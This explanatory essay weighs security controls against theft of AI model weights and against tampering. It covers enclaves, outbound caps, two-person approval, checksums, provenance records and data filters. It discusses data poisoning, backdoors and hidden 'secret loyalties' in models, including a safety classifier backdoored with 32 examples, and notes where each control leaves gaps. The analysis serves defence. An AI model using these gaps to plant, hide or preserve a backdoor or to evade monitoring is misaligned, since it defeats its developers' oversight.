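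According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to say that material had been redacted. Anthropic had agreed to cooperate with this assessment, which measured the pace of its research. Searching a model for a loyalty that the company's leaders wanted to hide would be much harder, since those leaders could decide which records the auditors received. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also relied on drafts and other material that Anthropic supplied.

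Companies can also divide authority among their staff. Forethought suggests that separate teams should write the rules for a model's behaviour, turn those rules into training data and run the training, so that nobody controls the whole process. Several people would review all the code, and the company would keep the finished model's checksum in more than one safe place. Two people could still conspire to write and approve malicious code. The arrangement also loses much of its value if every team relies on AI systems that answer to the same executive, so Forethought wants different human teams to keep control of different stages even after AI can do all the work.

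Forethought accepts that a powerful leader might abolish these checks, but thinks they would still reduce the risk. A company can't change its government contracts alone, and a board or a group of employees might defend powers they already had. Forethought also expects that many would-be plotters would take an easy chance but would not spend years creating one. This guess is plausible, but there is no direct evidence for it from AI companies.

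Cross-checking models from competing developers could also help. If an army bought AI from several companies, a single disloyal executive could not control all of it. This protection could weaken if one company moved far ahead of the rest, and it would be weaker than it looked if all the companies had used the same outside AI system to develop their models.

Protection against theft and protection against disloyal leaders conflict most clearly over whether to merge frontier development into one national project. Forethought acknowledges that a merger could make weights harder to steal and reduce racing between companies. But it advises against one unless other risks make it necessary, because the government would depend on a single supplier, with no equally advanced organisation to audit it. If a merger went ahead, Forethought would want courts and legislators to oversee the project, several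 organisations to sell access to its models, and possibly the legislature to approve its senior appointments. A government concerned only with theft might reject some of these conditions, because they would give more people access to the project or knowledge of its work.

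## Which defences cover both attacks and where extra effort should go

Some security controls hinder both weight theft and weight tampering, while others mainly hinder one. A few help against one attack but make the other easier.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues is a good source of specific controls because it lists each one as an addition to the general catalogue from NIST, the US standards agency. Much of its detail concerns secrecy, though, and Banerjee and Aarne provide more of the measures against tampering. The table sorts the main controls by the attack they do most to prevent.

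| Control | Mainly prevents | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access limits | Both | Poisoned public data; leaders who set the limits | Fewer people can work on the model |
| Staff vetting | Both | Outsiders; insiders who pass | Slow hiring, loss of privacy |
| Two-person approval | Both | Collusion; changes the approver cannot judge | Delay |
| Signed code | Both | Approved training code running on poisoned data | Testing every program first |
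| Outbound limits | Theft | Copies carried out by hand | Training one model across several sites |
| Isolated networks | Theft | Insiders; poison in imported data | Work only from secure sites |
| Encryption | Theft | People who hold the keys | Specialised hardware |
| Checksums at serving time | Tampering | Corruption that predates the checksum | Small |
| Provenance records | Tampering | Harmful data that nobody recognises | Storage |
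| Write-protected data | Tampering | Poison that arrived before the lock | Awkward corrections |
| Independent copies for audit | Tampering | Changes nobody thinks to look for | More copies to guard |

### Controls that serve both aims

The SL5 draft confines the most sensitive models to Weight Enclaves, isolated groups of machines that each occupy a single building. Training, fine-tuning, running the model and studying its internals all need the weights, so they happen inside the enclave, while other research happens outside. Someone who can't reach the enclave can't copy or edit the weights. This would be a large change from recent practice. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware, including laptops.

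Access limits protect against both theft and tampering only if they restrict writing as well as reading, and cover training data and code as well as weights. An engineer with no access to the enclave may still be able to add a few hundred documents to a dataset that will later enter it.

Vetting works against both attacks because it looks for untrustworthy people, whether they would steal weights or tamper with them. Thiergart and colleagues would give every job one of five sensitivity levels. All staff would complete a background questionnaire modelled on the US government's, and the company would also interview those at the top two levels and their referees. It would screen staff again every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. They concede in the draft that private vetting has inherent limits against the attackers they consider, and that companies may need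 the government's help. That help could be hard to get. In the talk, Thiergart said that US clearances take too long for the AI industry and that a very high proportion of its technical staff are not US citizens.

Two-person approval is the control that most clearly protects against both weight theft and tampering. The draft calls for it on sensitive operations involving weights, with at least one approver from the most heavily vetted level. A company can enforce the rule by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can act alone. Banerjee and Aarne want several people to approve changes to datasets, updates to data filters and the release of a model.

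Two-person approval can help against both attacks, but it probably works less well against tampering than against theft. To approve an export, the second person only has to know whether that file is supposed to be exported. To approve 10,000 new training examples, they would have to judge whether the examples might change the model in a way nobody intended, and a busy approver will usually sign anyway. Even careful checking may miss the problem, since Draganov and colleagues' poisoned examples got past filters when the defenders knew the method.

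Signed code has a similar weakness. Processors inside an enclave would run only programs that the developer had tested and signed, so an intruder could not start a program to copy or edit the weights. But an approved training program will also train on poisoned data. Thiergart and colleagues also worry that an attacker could leak data by chaining individually harmless operations. An attacker might be able to alter weights the same way, though the draft discusses only leaks.

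The draft requires code to be signed but has no equivalent control for weights, such as requiring servers to check the model they load against an approved checksum. This is probably because a developer can add such a check at short notice, and this version covers only measures that take years to prepare. A developer that implemented everything in the draft would still need to add this protection separately.

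### Controls that mainly stop theft

The draft's outbound limit is a hardware-enforced cap on the data leaving an enclave, so it holds even if nobody notices the theft. It relies on the model being much larger than the outputs people need from it. To stay under the cap, a developer could process results inside the enclave and send out only a summary, or strip the model's written reasoning from its replies. The developer would move anything larger on encrypted, physically protected storage devices.

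Developers that train one model across several sites have to exchange updates between them constantly, and Thiergart and colleagues accept that the cap may make such training infeasible. They speculate that sites could instead exchange updates once a day on physical media. They have not settled how low the cap should be.

The enclaves belong to a wider network with no outside connection. Traffic between sites on that network passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. Isolation mainly protects against theft, but it also makes it harder for a remote intruder to edit the weights. It cannot keep out poisoned data, because developers have to import data from outside.

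For that, the draft has a separate control, which keeps all outside data in a staging area, physically separate from internal systems, until automated screening clears it. People then review what the screening flags, or a sample if there is too much. Developers also record which version of the detector screened which data, so that they can scan old data again when detectors improve. Keeping these records seems to take little effort for the protection it adds, since nobody expects today's detectors to catch everything.

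Some of the physical measures do little against tampering because they are designed to stop an attacker from reading the model rather than changing it. For example, computers give off faint radio signals that a nearby spy can read, so the draft calls for shielded racks around the machines that process the most sensitive models. The shielding has to weaken the signals by 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion.

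A developer also has to decide early whether to count sabotage as a threat, because the draft's building rules depend on it. The draft does not list the requirements each choice would add, but Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and warn that nobody can retrofit such facilities quickly. A company that plans a building in 2026 only for theft could be unable to adapt it quickly when sabotage becomes the bigger worry.

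### Controls that mainly stop tampering

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers regularly compare the checksum of the model on their servers with the approved one, ideally through a hardware channel that an intruder on the server can't influence. This takes little time, since a machine that reads 10 gigabytes a second would read a two-terabyte file in a little over three minutes.

Customers can't do this themselves, because they don't have the file. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent checks on AI companies, describes emerging techniques that might reveal a significant change to the weights from the model's answers alone, but says researchers need to understand their limits much better. These techniques would help a government department check whether today's model is the one it tested last month, but they would not reveal a backdoor that was already there during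 the test.

A full provenance record would take far more storage than a checksum. Banerjee and Aarne describe one that could store, at every step of training, the weights before and after, the batch of data and the random seeds, among other things. For a two-terabyte model trained for 100,000 steps, saving one copy of the weights per step would take 200,000 terabytes. They acknowledge that storage would be a major bottleneck and that the idea needs more research. A developer could get much of the benefit by recording the data, its order, the seeds and the code, and saving the weights only occasionally. Investigators could then rerun a suspicious stretch of training, at least approximately.

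When one model writes training data for another, Banerjee and Aarne also want the record to name the model that wrote each sample. If that model later turns out to have a hidden loyalty, the developer will know which models were trained on samples it wrote.

Write-protected storage lets people add data but not change what is already there. It stops an insider from poisoning a dataset after reviewers have approved it. It also preserves the whole training set, which a developer can later run through the finished model to search for a backdoor. For this reason, Banerjee considers finding ways to make training data tamper-proof a high priority.

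The filters that screen the data need protection too, because an attacker who can weaken a filter doesn't have to evade it. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting samples that a working filter should catch and raising the alarm if they get through. This would reveal a filter that was broken outright, but perhaps not one with a backdoor. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier, a model that screens for harmful content. The classifier's general performance suffered so little that testers could have missed the change. That is a good reason to get some monitoring tools from a supplier that the same attacker is unlikely to have compromised.

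### Where the controls conflict

Keeping independent copies of the weights is the clearest example of a defence against tampering that makes theft easier. To find out what someone changed, an auditor needs an earlier version of the model, stored where the suspect could not alter it. But each extra copy is another one to steal, and a provenance record can contain thousands of checkpoints. The developer can avoid most of this risk by giving the auditor only checksums, which are useless to a thief. Checksums show that a file has changed but not what the change does, so somebody still has to keep a few full copies. Encrypting those copies with a key split between the developer and the auditor would be a reasonable compromise.

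Secrecy creates the opposite conflict. Banerjee and Aarne recommend dividing the work on data filters among several teams so that no insider understands the whole system. They acknowledge that this lowers productivity, may make the filters worse, and gives more power to the few people who know how everything fits together. Brundage similarly warns that dividing up information puts fewer "eyeballs" on research problems.

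The same goes for noticing tampering. If ten people see a dataset and each has an independent 10% chance of spotting something odd, the chance that at least one of them will is 65%. With three people, it is 27%. Sharing the details of training more widely than the weights would reduce the conflict, but it would also give anyone trying to steal research ideas more people to target.

The SL5 draft's rules create two more conflicts between preventing theft and detecting tampering, although the draft does not discuss them. A monitor might catch a model serving someone else by reading its written reasoning, but if developers strip out that reasoning to save outbound capacity, the monitoring has to happen inside the enclave. The draft also bans interactive coding there, so researchers looking for a backdoor in the weights would have to get each new program tested and signed before running it. That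 is tolerable for routine work, but it could make hidden behaviour much harder to find, because the search depends on following up one odd result after another.

Defences can also slow a company's work. Brundage thinks companies could not accept a measure that slowed their research or products by, say, half, because none of them leads its nearest competitor by more than a few months. In the talk, Thiergart said that the extreme division of information typical of US government programmes would reduce productivity prohibitively. Banerjee and Aarne say much the same about many of their own proposals against tampering, so neither set of defences has a clear advantage here. Companies do accept some delay. Associated Press' *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic put off a training run by at least six weeks, though this doesn't show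 how much any particular control would slow a company down.

### The case for theft first

Brundage makes the best argument for concentrating on theft, which is that weights can be protected. As RAND also noted, the file is very large and few people need direct access to it. Brundage compares weights to the private keys that secure websites rely on. Billions of people depend on those keys every day, and the keys' owners routinely protect them from theft.

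Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) gives a slightly harsher account of the *Financial Times* story than Faisal does, placing OpenAI and Anthropic below SL3. It adds that experts want stronger safeguards and more investment. Preventing theft also prevents some tampering, since a stolen copy is the obvious starting point for a model swap. Thiergart makes the related point that a thief could use stolen research secrets to plan better-informed sabotage.

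However, Brundage was answering people who think that nobody can keep AI systems from the best state hackers, or that trying would slow research too much. The essay argues that weights are better to protect than algorithms or product plans, and does not compare theft with tampering. The features that make a weight file easy to guard also make direct tampering fairly easy to prevent. Few people need to change the file, and a checksum exposes any change. Brundage's argument does support dealing with attacks on the file before the harder problem of poisoned data.

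### The case for giving tampering equal standing

Banerjee argues that even perfect protection against theft would leave a developer exposed to tampering. Banerjee and *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* also cite the neglect of tampering as a reason to put more effort into preventing it. The first measures against a neglected problem are often cheap and effective.

It is uncertain how far this holds for poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a model with 5 trillion parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens. They assume that about 287,000 poisoned tokens would be enough for a backdoor, as in Souly and colleagues' experiment with much smaller models. A filter that caught 99.9% of the poison would force the attacker to supply a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens. That would be harder to do unnoticed, though Banerjee and Aarne present the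 result as bad news because 287 million tokens is still only 0.00029% of the training data. The filter would help against an outsider who can't study it, but not against an insider who can write poison that it misses.

Banerjee is also unsure how worrying ordinary backdoors are, given the trade-off between reach and secrecy. Much of the case therefore rests on secret loyalties, which Banerjee expects to become a serious risk within a few years. Since this is a forecast, a developer might reasonably wait before paying for expensive defences against them. But it needs to start keeping records now, because without them nobody can later reconstruct what went into a model.

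### The case for one programme

Thiergart's talk treats stolen weights, stolen research secrets, sabotage and untrustworthy AI systems as threats that a single security effort should address. Thiergart argues that if China catches up with the United States, it will have less reason to steal American models, but both countries will have more reason to sabotage each other's. If the two were level when AI began to automate AI research, even a short setback might put the victim permanently behind. A programme that dealt only with theft would therefore be much less useful when the danger was greatest.

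It also makes little practical sense for separate teams to guard the same engineers and servers, because an attacker who bribes an engineer or breaks into a server may be able to steal the weights or tamper with them.

These positions differ mostly over what to fund first. Banerjee and Aarne want more attention on tampering, but they also want protections against it added to the existing security standards, because competing frameworks would confuse the industry. They propose three levels to match SL3, SL4 and SL5. The lowest would stop about ten experienced professionals with up to $1 million. The middle one would stop a team of about 100 working for a year with up to $10 million, and the highest would stop the kind of state operation that the SL5 draft addresses. Nothing in Brundage's essay conflicts with this proposal.

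If a company with a single programme reports one security level for both attacks, its staff will tend to improve whatever is easiest to measure, which is usually protection against theft. Supporters of a single programme say little about this danger. Reporting separate security levels for theft and tampering would make it harder to hide neglect of tampering.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has spent heavily on preventing theft and much less on preventing tampering, and can afford one more unit of effort. It estimates the expected loss that remains from each, which is the chance that an attack succeeds multiplied by the harm it would do. In this invented example, the estimates are 1.5 for theft and 3 for tampering, in arbitrary units.

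| Use of the next unit of effort | Saved on theft | Saved on tampering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the loss from theft | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Halve the loss from tampering | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Cut the loss from tampering by 20% | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Shared control that cuts both by 30% | 0.45 | 0.9 | 1.35 |
| Secrecy rule that cuts theft by 30% but raises tampering by 20% | 0.45 | −0.6 | −0.15 |

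If a unit of effort can halve either loss, the developer should spend it on tampering, because tampering causes the larger loss. If the available measures would cut the loss from tampering by less than 25%, for example by only 20%, the effort is better spent on theft. The shared control reduces losses more than spending on theft alone and nearly as much as the best option, and it doesn't require anyone to know how to halve the loss from tampering.

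Tractability, meaning how much a unit of effort achieves, therefore matters as much as the size of the problem. Neglect matters less directly. It is useful evidence that cheap measures remain, but giving tampering extra weight for being neglected would be double counting, because the developer's past spending has already reduced the loss from theft to 1.5.

The best use of extra effort can also change after the first unit. In the pessimistic case, a unit of effort cuts the loss from tampering by only 20%. The first unit should then go to theft, where it halves the loss to 0.75. A second unit there would save another 0.375, but a unit directed at tampering would save 0.6, so the second unit should go to tampering. Putting theft first therefore does not mean giving it all the effort.

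The estimates of loss matter too, and nobody has good ones. If the remaining loss from tampering were 1 instead of 3, halving it would save only 0.5, and extra effort would again do more good against theft.

### Where the next unit should go

Some kinds of tampering are much easier to prevent than others, so a single tractability percentage for all of them is misleading. Checking the weights on the servers should prevent most model swaps at little cost, so a developer that does not yet do this should probably start there. Extending the existing approval rules for weights to cover datasets and training code should probably be an early priority too. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends applying such rules to executives as well, which costs little money but may meet more resistance than any other measure on the list.

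Poisoned data is closer to the 20% case. Today's filters are limited, so a company that spends much more on them may gain little, but research into better filters could help every developer. Brundage argues that governments should pay for research on protecting weights because no company captures all of the benefit, and the argument is at least as strong for research on detecting poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne want US research agencies to fund programmes on detecting subverted models, securing the systems that train them and controlling models that nobody can fully trust.

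Hardware limits on outgoing data are still worthwhile against theft, because they protect the weights even when every other precaution has failed. They take longer to install than a checksum, which is a reason to order the equipment early, but not to prioritise it over quick checks.

Developers could replace some of the guesswork with tests. Banerjee and Aarne propose that the US government pay expert teams to attack AI companies. Intelligence agencies would try to break in, while private specialists would start with some access and try to corrupt a test model. The specialists would begin with every advantage, including knowledge of the defences, and lose some of these advantages each round until the developer learned how much protection it needed to catch them. Running the same attack with and without a control would give at least a rough percentage for a calculation like the one above.

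Banerjee and Aarne are not sure how to run such a test for poisoned pre-training data. The poison would have to survive all the later stages of training, so no one would know whether the attack had worked until those were finished. If it succeeded in a real model, the company might have to restart training. For now, developers have to decide how much to spend on defending against this threat without a good measure of what the spending achieves.
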